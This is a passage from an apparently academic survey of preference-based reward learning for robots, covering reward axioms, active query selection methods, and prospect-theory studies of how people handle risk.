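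With only the four standard axioms, they can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that has happened, so the robot would have to remember it all. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they add a fifth axiom. Without discounting, it says that for any two histories h₁ and h₂ and any extra step t,

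$$\tfrac12\,(t\cdot h_1) + \tfrac12\,h_2 \;\sim\; \tfrac12\,(t\cdot h_2) + \tfrac12\,h_1$$

where t · h means that t happens before h, and ~ means that the person is indifferent. In other words, if a coin toss decides between two histories, the person doesn't mind which of them the extra step is attached to.

Suppose the extra step is a one-minute wait, and the two histories are a clean delivery and a collision. The risk-neutral customer loses one point from whichever run includes the wait, so they don't mind which one it is. The wait might lower the utility of the customer with the curved utility by one unit on the clean run and two on the run with the collision, so they would rather have it before the clean run. This customer satisfies the original four axioms but violates the fifth. Distorting probabilities, by contrast, conflicts with the independence axiom. The first four axioms therefore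 justify averaging, and the fifth justifies adding up rewards.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a step reward r and a discount γ, which may vary from step to step, such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and the person ranks lotteries by the average of u.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives a similar equation from the standard axioms and a condition of consistency over time, following earlier work by Pitis. In the logistic choice model, a noisily rational person often picks the worse of two options, which a strict maximiser would never do. To allow for this, the paper applies the independence axiom only to chance in the environment, so the person's own randomness doesn't count as a violation.

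### Goals that a step reward can't express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that if two step rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, their totals over a trajectory can differ only in scale and by a constant. This holds when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is in practice. A designer who wants a risk-averse robot therefore can't get one by replacing the reward with a curved version. In the example with two trips, the square-root utility gives 4 units for the first 16 points and only 1.66 for the next 16, but a step reward has to give the same trip the same credit each time.

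Some environments are exceptions. If the robot can never reach the same state by two different paths, the state records the past, so the reward can depend on that past. Skalse and Abate reply that the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and that the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour elsewhere. That would remove one of the main reasons for learning a reward, which is to use it in places the person never saw.

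Some tasks that involve no risk also can't be expressed as a reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task that amounts to turning left at one of two junctions and right at the other, in either order. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then left and right must be equally good at each junction, so turning left at both is optimal too, and no step reward can single out the two acceptable policies. They also generated random tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks had no suitable reward. Sometimes a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, but no single reward works in both.

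Abel and colleagues assume that the agent maximises expected discounted reward, so their examples aren't evidence against averaging itself. Bowling and colleagues trace the junction problem to the fifth axiom. There are more expressive ways to state goals. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that rewards with several components can specify any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that temporal logic formulas can express a task like the junction one, although they can't express some orderings that ordinary rewards can.

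Safety limits can conflict with independence. For example, the rule "use the fastest route with at most a 1% chance of a collision" ranks the slow route above the square, where the chance is 2%. A coin toss between the square and the slow route gives a 1% chance of a collision and an earlier average arrival, so the rule ranks it above the slow route. A coin toss between the slow route and itself is still the slow route, so mixing both options with the same third option has reversed their order. Bowling and colleagues give a similar, more abstract example. Goals that a person can't compare at all conflict with completeness, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that designers should be aware that using a reward always excludes such goals.

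Bowling and colleagues reply to some of these challenges. On risk, they consider an agent that gets a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, and tries to maximise its average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding the first reward to the state. This works for the example, but a variance penalty also violates independence, which a larger state can't fix. With a penalty of 3, the agent prefers a certain reward of 1 to a certain 0, yet a coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0.

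They respond to psychologists' evidence of irrational choices by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. Someone might have a goal that satisfies every axiom and still choose badly. This response is reasonable when a designer has thought carefully about what a robot should do and writes the reward by hand. But a program that learns from comparisons has only the person's choices as evidence. If those choices involve gambles that the person misjudges, a program that assumes expected utility will treat the misjudgements as part of the goal.

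## Better questions and richer feedback under the same assumption, 2018 to 2026

After 2017, robotics researchers who built on this method mostly tried to make its questions quicker to produce, easier to answer and more informative. They changed what the robot shows and how the person can reply, but nearly always kept the same model, in which the person adds up weighted features and makes random mistakes.

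### Ten questions at a time

Bıyık and Sadigh's batch methods choose ten questions at once to shorten the wait between them, and several people with similar tastes can share the answering. But the program chooses each batch before seeing any of the answers to it, so it needs more answers in total.

The ten questions with the highest individual scores make a poor batch, because many of them are nearly the same question. Biyik and colleagues start from a shortlist of 200, but finding the best ten would mean evaluating about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations, so they use shortcuts. One shortcut repeatedly takes the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one. The method they recommend uses a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. In its simplest form, the probability of picking two questions with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s is proportional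 to

$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1 - s^2)$$

Two questions that each score 0.2 and have a similarity of 0.9 get a value of 0.0003. Replacing the second question with one that scores only 0.15 but has a similarity of 0.1 to the first raises the value to 0.0009, so the more varied pair is three times as likely. The program looks for the most probable batch by adding one question at a time.

The researchers added these methods to the APReL software library, where users can combine them with different rules for scoring a question.

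### Information gain

The 2017 method scores a question by volume removal. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues proposed scoring it instead by *information gain*, which is how much the answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the weights.

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is zero when one possibility is certain and 1.58 bits when three are equally likely. Writing I for the person's answer, as before, the information gain of a question is

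$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_I\left[H(w \mid I)\right] \;=\; H(I) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(I \mid w)\right]$$

The left side is the expected drop in the entropy of the belief. The right side equals it and is easier to interpret. Its first term measures how hard the answer is for the program to predict, and its second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate weights. The best questions therefore have answers that are hard for the program to predict but clear to the person.

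Suppose the three candidates from the worked example, (0.9, 0.1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.9), each have a probability of one third. Trajectory A has features (2, 0) and trajectory B has features (0, 2). Under the three candidates, the person picks A with probabilities of 83%, 50% and 17%. These average 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. The answer has an entropy of 0.65 bits under the first and last candidates and 1 bit under the middle one, which averages 0.77 bits. The information gain is 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 bits. The left side gives the same result, since either answer reduces the entropy of the belief from 1.58 bits to 1.35.

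With a sample of M weight vectors in place of the full belief, the program calculates

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{I}\sum_{w} p(I \mid w)\,\log_2\frac{M\,p(I \mid w)}{\sum_{w'}p(I \mid w')}$$

This uses the same answer probabilities as volume removal, so it takes about the same amount of computing.

If the two trajectories are identical, both terms equal 1 bit, so the information gain is zero, the lowest possible. Volume removal under the logistic formula gives this same useless question the highest possible score.

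This failure depends on the likelihood formula. The proof relies on the probabilities of the two answers adding up to 1, which isn't true of the 2017 method's approximation, min(1, exp(I w·ψ)). When the trajectories are identical, the approximation gives both answers a likelihood of 1, so neither answer removes any volume and the score is zero, compared with 0.27 for the question in the example. Palan and colleagues describe volume removal with this approximation, so their version would not favour identical trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues used the logistic formula when they compared the two scoring rules.

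The rules can also disagree about sensible questions. After the person picks B, volume removal ranks a new question (whether they would give up 2 units of speed for 1 unit of distance) above a repeat of the first. Information gain ranks the repeat higher, at 0.17 bits compared with 0.10, because the new question would be harder for people to answer. But the calculation of 0.17 bits assumes that the second answer is independent evidence, which it may not be.

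One way to discourage repeats is to subtract a penalty from each question's information gain. The penalty can reflect the time the person needs to answer or the number of similar questions they have already seen. The program stops when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues' proof that this is the best time to stop covers only further questions fixed in advance. A program that adapts its questions to the answers might gain more from a later question than from the next one, so the rule could in principle stop it too early.

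The guarantee for the whole series of questions has a similar problem. The 2019 paper argued that choosing the best next question is nearly as good as planning the whole series, as Sadigh and colleagues had shown for volume removal. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), says that information gain has no such guarantee, because one answer can make the next question more useful, even though returns diminish over a fixed list of questions.

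### Were the questions really easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested information gain on 100 random reward functions in each of four simulated tasks. It learned faster than volume removal in all four, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes. Fifteen people then answered questions about simulated driving and tossing, and 12 answered questions about Fetch, a real one-armed mobile robot. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

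Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three experiments. In driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and preferred the behaviour planned from the weights learned with information gain. The researchers did not compare the final behaviour on the real robot.

Both methods picked their questions from a prepared list of 500,000 random pairs. This may have disadvantaged volume removal, which wrongly favours nearly identical pairs, because a thorough search is more likely to find such pairs than the original local search.

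The simulations also included an "about equal" answer, modelled by adding a threshold δ that the difference in reward has to overcome. With δ = 1, a person shown two identical trajectories calls them equal 46% of the time and picks each of them 27% of the time. This option helped volume removal considerably, because identical trajectories no longer got the highest score, but information gain still learned faster.

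The program uses the logistic formula to judge how easy a question is, so its judgement is only as accurate as that formula. The 2020 paper also mentions other researchers' finding that information-gain questions, which concentrate on what the robot doesn't know, may lead people to think it has learned less than it has.

### Starting from a demonstration

A demonstration contains far more information than one comparison but is usually less accurate. Palan and colleagues' method, *DemPref*, uses demonstrations to get a rough idea of the weights and comparisons to refine it. Given a demonstration ξ_D, the starting belief is

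$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(\beta_D\,w\cdot\varphi(\xi_D)\right)$$

inside the unit ball, where β_D measures how far to trust the demonstration. If someone demonstrates trajectory A from the worked example and β_D = 1, the belief in the three candidates moves from one third each to 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12. The formula is a simplification. A full noisily rational model would also take account of the other trajectories the person could have demonstrated, since a candidate that rates A highly might rate some of those even higher.

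In simulation, one demonstration plus ten comparisons matched the accuracy of 30 comparisons alone in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with an arm. More demonstrations did not always help. On the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because they led the program to assign too much probability to the wrong weights.

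Palan and colleagues also tried adding a third option to each question, starting with the demonstration. The person ranks all three trajectories, and the top-ranked one becomes the third option in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor. In driving, ten such questions achieved what took well over 25 questions without the third option.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They used DemPref (without the third option) with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with five demonstrations. Participants thought the robot did the task better with DemPref and said they would rather use DemPref again. They didn't find it easier to use, and several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question.

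Many robots trained only on demonstrations didn't reach for the goal because they had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. In one of the tests, the obstacle was closer to the arm than it had been in training.

The 2020 paper argues that demonstrations should always come first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but the program can choose better questions once it has one. This argument is sound for a single question but weaker for a series, because the best first question may leave less useful ones to follow. In simulation, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

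Bıyık and colleagues also cite attitudes to risk as a reason not to rely on demonstrations alone. People may act too cautiously or too boldly when outcomes are uncertain, and the researchers say comparisons do not have similar problems. This is reasonable for their own comparisons, where both outcomes are known, but the same attitudes could affect people's answers if the questions involved gambles.

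### Curved rewards and sliders

In a mini-golf task designed by Bıyık and colleagues, a robot arm hits a ball towards one of eight targets, and people differ about which target is best. If the features are the speed and angle of the shot, a linear reward always favours an extreme speed or angle, so it can't represent someone whose favourite target is in the middle. The designer could add the distance to each target as a feature, but that would add many more weights to learn.

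The researchers instead used a Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar trajectories have similar rewards. In their version, the similarity of two trajectories falls as the squared distance between their features grows. If the person prefers A to B, the estimated reward rises for trajectories like A and falls for trajectories like B. The program picks questions by information gain. In simulations and a user study, the method needed less data than several alternatives, but its calculations are practical only with few features.

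This method also replaces the logistic formula with Thurstone's Case V from 1927, which is based on a bell curve.

A Gaussian process could represent the curved utility of the cautious delivery customer. But this customer ranks finished runs in the same order as the risk-neutral customer, so only how often they make mistakes could distinguish them. Few people would make mistakes when one of the runs ends in a collision.

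*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* keeps the linear reward and changes the answer. People move a slider between two trajectories to show how much they prefer one of them. Without noise, the position of the slider is

$$\frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories for this person, and α, between 0 and 1, determines how large a difference moves the slider all the way to the end. The full model adds bell-curve noise and rounds the result to the nearest step on the slider.

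An ordinary answer shows only which side of a boundary the weights are on. A slider position between the ends gives an equation that the weights must satisfy. The researchers prove that, without noise, the worst estimate still possible after slider answers is no worse than the worst one still possible after ordinary answers to the same questions. In a driving simulation and two studies with a robot that serves drinks, people's slider answers led to better learning than ordinary answers did.

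One scale may not suit every question, though. The delivery customer's three runs are worth 7, 10 and −100, so the largest difference is 110. With α = 1, the slider moves by 3/110, or 0.03, when the customer compares the two clean runs. A slider with steps of 0.1 would record this as no preference. With α = 0.1, the same comparison would move the slider by 0.27, but any comparison with the collision would push it to the end, so its position wouldn't show how much worse the collision is.

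Under the model's assumption, the slider measures differences in reward between outcomes, which do not provide the cardinal utility that choices between lotteries require. The cautious customer and the risk-neutral one agree about every reward, so they put the slider in the same place, even though they want the robot to take different routes.

### Learning only what changes behaviour

Choosing questions by information gain can reduce uncertainty about the weights that makes no difference to what the robot does. In a town where no detour takes more than an hour, a robot that knows the outcome of every route will avoid a collision whether the contact weight is −110 or −210, so questions that distinguish these weights would waste the customer's time.

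The *max regret* rule, which Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2020, is one of the two ways of choosing questions in the slider method. The program considers pairs of plausible weight vectors, plans the best trajectory for each vector, and calculates how much reward would be lost if the robot planned for one and the person had the other. It then shows the person the pair of trajectories with the greatest potential loss, after allowing for how probable the weights are.

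In 2024 Evan Ellis, Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define when two reward functions count as equivalent, for example when they rank behaviours in the same order. Their method then chooses questions to find the right group of equivalent reward functions. It did better than choosing questions by ordinary information gain in a synthetic problem, an assistive robot task and a language task.

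The definition needs to cover the situations the robot will face. The weights −110 and −210 are equivalent when the robot knows how each trip will end, but they lead to different routes when the square carries a 2% risk of collision. A program that stopped asking because the two weights seemed equivalent would lack the information it needed to choose between those routes.

### Designing the environment as well

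If every street in the neighbourhood has the same surface, comparing two routes cannot show whether a customer minds the robot driving on grass. Earlier methods usually generated their questions in one fixed setting. *CRED* also designs the setting, using two nested searches.

The inner search looks for a good question in a given environment:

1. Draw many weight vectors from the belief and keep a varied selection.
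2. For each one, work out the best trajectory, as if those weights were the person's true ones.
3. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these trajectories and return the best pair.

The outer search changes the environment and repeats the inner search. It can adjust the wind in a spacecraft-landing game, the positions of objects on a table or the surfaces of streets on a map. Since each trial is slow, the program uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and next tries an environment where the predicted result is good or very uncertain.

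The researchers measured accuracy by the correlation between true and learned rewards over a range of feature values. With ten simulated users, CRED reached 0.998 in landing, 0.979 on the tabletop and 0.906 in navigation. Removing either half of the method usually made it less accurate. Random trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED in navigation, but many of them did not reach the goal, and people later found them harder to judge.

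In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The median correlations were:

| Method | Tabletop | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Trajectories based on the average of the belief | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's differences from the other methods were all statistically significant, except against random trajectories on the tabletop. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED and rated its questions a median of 6 out of 7 for ease, compared with 4.5 and 5 for the other methods.

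The experimenters told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the arm away from electronics or the delivery robot off asphalt. They needed a known reward to measure accuracy, so the study tests how well people can pass on preferences they were given. The true reward also contained exact weights for factors like path length, which the instructions apparently described only in words. Some of the error in navigation may come from participants who followed the instructions but weighted these factors differently.

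CRED's formal model allows actions to have uncertain results, but its questions still show one trajectory for each option. The researchers use the linear reward and the logistic formula. They mention that a delivery robot might need to learn trade-offs between efficiency and risk, but in the experiments these appear only as features such as the type of terrain.

### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

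Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee may carefully keep it away from a laptop but give little thought to how close it gets to people. A program that treats everything in these demonstrations as intentional may infer that the person doesn't mind the robot coming close to people. It then uses its first few questions to correct this mistake.

Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu address this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They use an earlier method to sort the features into three groups. Variation in the demonstrations shows which relevant features the person taught clearly and which they left unclear, and a language model identifies features that are irrelevant to the task. The program then summarises its belief from the demonstrations as a normal distribution and edits it:

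- For clearly taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations showed.
- For unclear features, it discards the demonstrations and treats all weights as equally likely.
- For irrelevant features, it keeps the weights close to zero.

Most of the uncertainty is now about the unclear features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically leads to questions about them. The program can also identify an uncertain feature for the person and ask them to focus on it.

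To model the effect of this request, the researchers give each feature its own β in the choice formula, set to zero for any feature the person ignores. In the worked example, someone with weights of (0.9, 0.1) normally picks trajectory B 17% of the time, because they care mostly about speed. If they follow a request to consider only distance, they pick it 55% of the time. Their answer then gives more information about whether they like distance at all, but none about how much speed they would give up for it.

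The simulations used two kitchen-like scenes with a robot arm, each with four relevant features and four distractions. The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest. Across all 20 combinations of scene and unclear features, the edited belief did 13.0% better than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where two features about a nearby person were unclear.

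Explanations helped early on. But when only one feature was unclear, performance peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the answers did not show how to balance that feature against the others. The researchers suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but leave this for later work.

Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without the edited belief, and with and without explanations. Each change significantly improved the learned rewards after ten questions, and the two worked best together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though participants did not significantly prefer having them. One person was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked being the one to weigh all the features.

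The experimenters gave the program the correct list of unclear features, so the study does not test whether the program can find them. They also told participants the four aims of the task and showed them three good trajectories. As with CRED, the results measure how well the program recovers a reward that somebody else chose.

### Why none of these programs asked about gambles

The methods differ in how they value a run and how they model the person's answers:

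| Method | Value of a run | Model of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Batches | Weighted sum of features | Logistic |
| Information gain | Weighted sum | Logistic, optionally with "about equal" |
| DemPref | Weighted sum | Logistic, extended to rankings |
| Gaussian process | Flexible function of features | Bell curve |
| Scale feedback | Weighted sum | Difference in reward, plus bell-curve noise |
| CRED | Weighted sum | Logistic |
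| *Asking Smarter Questions* | Weighted sum | Logistic, with attention to each feature |

In all of these studies, people compared definite runs rather than lotteries. Most of the models were deterministic, so they contained no lotteries. But adding chance to the environment would not by itself make a program ask people about their attitudes to risk.

Suppose the delivery robot could offer a choice between arriving three minutes early for certain and a coin toss between arriving on time and arriving six minutes early. Both options have the same average features, so a program that assumes risk neutrality predicts that the customer is equally likely to choose either one, whatever the reward weights. Asking the question would therefore give the program no information about the weights, and it would choose any question with a positive expected information gain instead. Better question selection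 under this assumption makes the program more likely to skip the questions that would most directly reveal the customer's attitude to risk.

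## Tests with people who face risk, 2017 to 2020

If people are assumed to be risk-neutral, there is no reason to ask them about gambles, so the first evidence on how people handle gambles came from economists and psychologists, who had been collecting it since the 1950s. From 2017, several robotics groups put people in situations with uncertain outcomes and checked whether a risk-neutral model could predict what they did.

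### Two choices that no utility function fits

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave 95 people hypothetical choices about money. In one, they chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain 3,000. In another, they chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The amounts were the same and both chances had been divided by four, but 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

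Set the utility of nothing to zero. For someone who maximises expected utility, the two majority choices mean that

$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.25\,u(3000) < 0.2\,u(4000)$$

Multiplying the second inequality by four gives u(3000) < 0.8 u(4000), which contradicts the first. Curving the utility function was enough to represent the cautious delivery customer, but no curve can remove this contradiction. The shares of participants who made each choice imply that at least 45% made both.

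Random mistakes don't explain the result either. In the logistic choice model, cutting both chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. That brings the answers closer to an even split but can't push them past it. If 80% of people choose the 3,000 the first time, the model predicts that 59% will choose it the second time. Letting people have different utilities can lower the prediction only to 56%, but just 35% of people actually chose it.

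Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain. They found that this makes a certain loss less acceptable, as 92% of participants preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to losing 3,000 for certain.

Professional experience with risk doesn't remove such effects. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The managers first chose between a certain $25,000 and a bet that paid $25,000 if the index did badly, nothing if it rose by a middling amount and $75,000 if it rose by more. The second choice was the same, except that both options paid nothing if the index did badly. The independence axiom requires the same choice both times, but 53% of the managers took the certain $25,000 first and the bet second.

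### How cumulative prospect theory values a gamble

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which Tversky and Kahneman set out in the same 1992 paper, starts from a *reference point*, often the status quo. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from that point. The *value function* turns a gain or loss x into a subjective value:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{a} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda\,(-x)^{b} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

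Exponents below 1 make each further unit matter less, for losses as well as gains. A λ above 1 makes losses matter more than gains of the same size. The *weighting functions* then distort probabilities, with one function for gains and another for losses:

$$w^{+}(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}} \qquad w^{-}(p) = \frac{p^{\delta}}{\left(p^{\delta} + (1-p)^{\delta}\right)^{1/\delta}}$$

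(This γ has nothing to do with discounting.) When γ and δ are below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these five numbers for each of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With these values, CPT reproduces both majority choices from 1979:

| Option | Value of the prize | Weight | Total |
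|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1,148 | 1 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.61 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 1,148 | 0.29 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.26 | 386 |

An 80% chance gives the larger prize 39% less weight than certainty would. But chances of 25% and 20% receive nearly the same weight, so the size of the prize decides the second choice.

Gambles with several prizes need more care. The 1979 theory distorted each probability separately. Applied to ten equally likely prizes between $91 and $100, this would give each prize a weight of 0.19 and the whole gamble a total weight of 1.86. A person would then prefer the gamble to a certain $150, although it never pays more than $100. CPT avoids this by ranking the outcomes and distorting cumulative probabilities. The decision weight d on outcome i is

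$$d_i = \begin{cases} w^{+}\bigl(P(\text{at least as good as } i)\bigr) - w^{+}\bigl(P(\text{better than } i)\bigr) & \text{for a gain} \\ w^{-}\bigl(P(\text{at least as bad as } i)\bigr) - w^{-}\bigl(P(\text{worse than } i)\bigr) & \text{for a loss} \end{cases}$$

and the value of the gamble is the sum of dᵢ v(xᵢ). If every outcome is a gain, the weights now add up to 1. The weight on an outcome depends on its rank as well as its probability. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of paying $200, a 10% chance of paying $100 and otherwise pays nothing. The weight on the $200 is 0.19, but the weight on the $100 is only 0.26 − 0.19 = 0.07.

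For the delivery customer, a natural reference point is the punctual delivery, which is worth 7. The route through the square then offers a 98% chance of gaining 3 and a 2% chance of losing 107. On average this is a gain of 0.8. Under CPT with the 1992 medians, the 98% chance has a weight of 0.87 and the 2% chance a weight of 0.06, so the total is

$$0.87 \times 2.63 - 0.062 \times 137.4 = -6.3$$

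and the customer wants the robot to take the empty street, which has a value of 0.

The formulas are less reliable in this example, because serious robot accidents usually have a probability below 5%. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting function fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but they warn that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether.

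### Caution in one situation, boldness in another

The 1992 data suggest that a person's caution varies with the odds and with whether they stand to gain or lose, which complicates the work of robot designers. The median participant valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 but a 95% chance at only $78. They would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, but no more than $84 to avoid a 95% chance. So people took risks when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided them when gains were likely or losses were unlikely. Of the 25 participants, 22 showed the complete pattern.

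The cash values of likely gains and unlikely losses had an average correlation of only 0.05 across participants, as did those of unlikely gains and likely losses. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion. A robot that learns how someone handles likely gains may therefore learn little about their attitude to a small chance of an accident.

### Drivers at a yellow light

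Kwon and colleagues tested whether CPT predicts people's choices better than their risk-neutral version of the noisily rational model.

In their first survey, 30 people imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The chance that the light would turn red before they got through was either 95% or 5%. Some questions stated the probability, some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and some gave no figure. Participants answered once with an eight-second limit and once without.

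Most people chose to stop in every condition, though stopping was the better choice on average at 95% and the worse one at 5%. When one option was much better on average, people chose it 93% of the time, so they weren't simply ignoring the stakes.

The researchers scored each model by the logarithm of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones, so lower scores are better. CPT scored −5.7 overall and the noisily rational model scored −3.3. All of CPT's advantage came from the 5% condition. The noisily rational model can't predict choices well in that condition because it always gives the option with the higher average reward at least a 50% chance. If most people choose the other option, the closest it can get is to predict an even split.

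CPT predicts stopping at a 5% risk. With the 1992 medians, a 5% chance of a loss has a weight of 11%, and a person would pay about $41 to avoid a 5% chance of the $500 ticket, an average loss of $25. But a curved utility function can also explain this choice, as it can explain buying insurance. Some participants may have stopped because running a red light is dangerous and illegal, which the payoffs don't reflect.

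### The tower that usually fell

In the second survey, 50 people chose which of two towers to build from cups with a robot arm. The stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Participants knew the points and learned the risk from videos, in which one of five unstable towers stayed up.

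People overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. CPT scored −8.7 and the noisily rational model −1.3. With natural logarithms, a model that gave each option a 50% chance would also score −1.3 if about 85% of people made the same choice.

Ten people then built towers with a real robot arm. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used CPT. The noisily rational robot predicted that people would choose the unstable tower and reached for the cups needed to build it. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials, so this robot often got in their way. With the CPT robot, the arm travelled a significantly shorter distance, and people finished significantly sooner and rated the work as more efficient. Their preference for the CPT robot was not quite statistically significant.

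### What the tower choice rules out

Choosing 20 points over an average of 21 contradicts risk neutrality, at least if points are all that people care about. It doesn't contradict expected utility. Suppose the utility of x points is xᵃ. The stable tower is better whenever

$$20^{a} > 0.2 \times 105^{a}$$

which holds for any exponent below 0.97. A curve that slight is almost a straight line. With an exponent of 0.88 and β = 1, an expected-utility model predicts that 88% of people will choose the stable tower.

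CPT with the 1992 medians does worse. It gives the 20% chance a weight of 0.26, which puts the value of the unstable tower at 15.7 and the stable one at 14.0, so it wrongly predicts that people will choose the unstable tower. Kwon and colleagues got a good fit because they estimated new parameters from their participants' answers. The survey therefore supports a model flexible enough to represent caution, but not the particular probability distortion that Tversky and Kahneman measured.

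Nobody asked a second question like those asked in 1979, which could have separated the explanations. It would have cut both chances to a quarter of their original values, offering a 25% chance of 20 points or a 5% chance of 105. Anyone who maximises expected utility and chose the stable tower must choose the 20 points again, so a switch by the majority would have counted against expected utility.

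The model-fit figures are also weaker evidence than they look. The researchers scored both models on the same choices they had used to fit them. In the tower survey, CPT had six adjustable numbers, including the noise parameter, to match a single share. The significance tests seem to count the 30 parameter sets the fitting program sampled, not the 50 people, so they show that the program reliably found a better fit but don't show that the result would hold for other people.

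The laboratory study avoids this problem because it measured time and movement. However, the robot's benefit came from predicting that people would choose the stable tower, and a robot that assumed a slightly curved utility would have made the same prediction.

An additional study did test the models on new choices. Seventeen people played two maze games, each with two possible versions that had different rewards. Players had a 95% chance of being in one version and a 5% chance of being in the other. Kwon and colleagues fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. CPT predicted significantly better. Twelve people gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. At least ten people must have done both, which fits the pattern of taking risks for unlikely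 gains and avoiding unlikely losses.

Even so, the only alternative model tested was risk-neutral. A utility function that rises steeply for large prizes and falls steeply for losses would also produce both choices. People may also have miscalculated because of the two-minute time limit.

In all these studies, the researchers supplied the rewards. The studies show that a robot can mispredict people even when it is given their rewards, but they don't measure how wrong its estimate of the rewards would be if it had to learn them from people's choices.

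### Inferring caution from the way people drive

Other researchers had already tried to infer rewards and attitudes to risk together, from demonstrations. In 2017, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, proposed that a person considers a whole set of probability distributions and judges each action by the worst average cost that any of them gives:

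$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

Here Z is the total cost and 𝒫 is the set. A person is risk-neutral if 𝒫 contains only the true distribution, and plans for the worst possible outcome if it contains every distribution. A delivery customer who thinks the collision risk could be anywhere from 1% to 5% values the square at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 and prefers the empty street.

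This model can also represent a dislike of unknown probabilities. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and no single estimate of the second urn's contents is consistent with both preferences.

The program infers the set by starting with every distribution and using each observed action to rule some out. In a simulated example with known costs, about 20 observations were enough to get close to the true set. When the costs are also unknown, the program estimates their weights along with the set.

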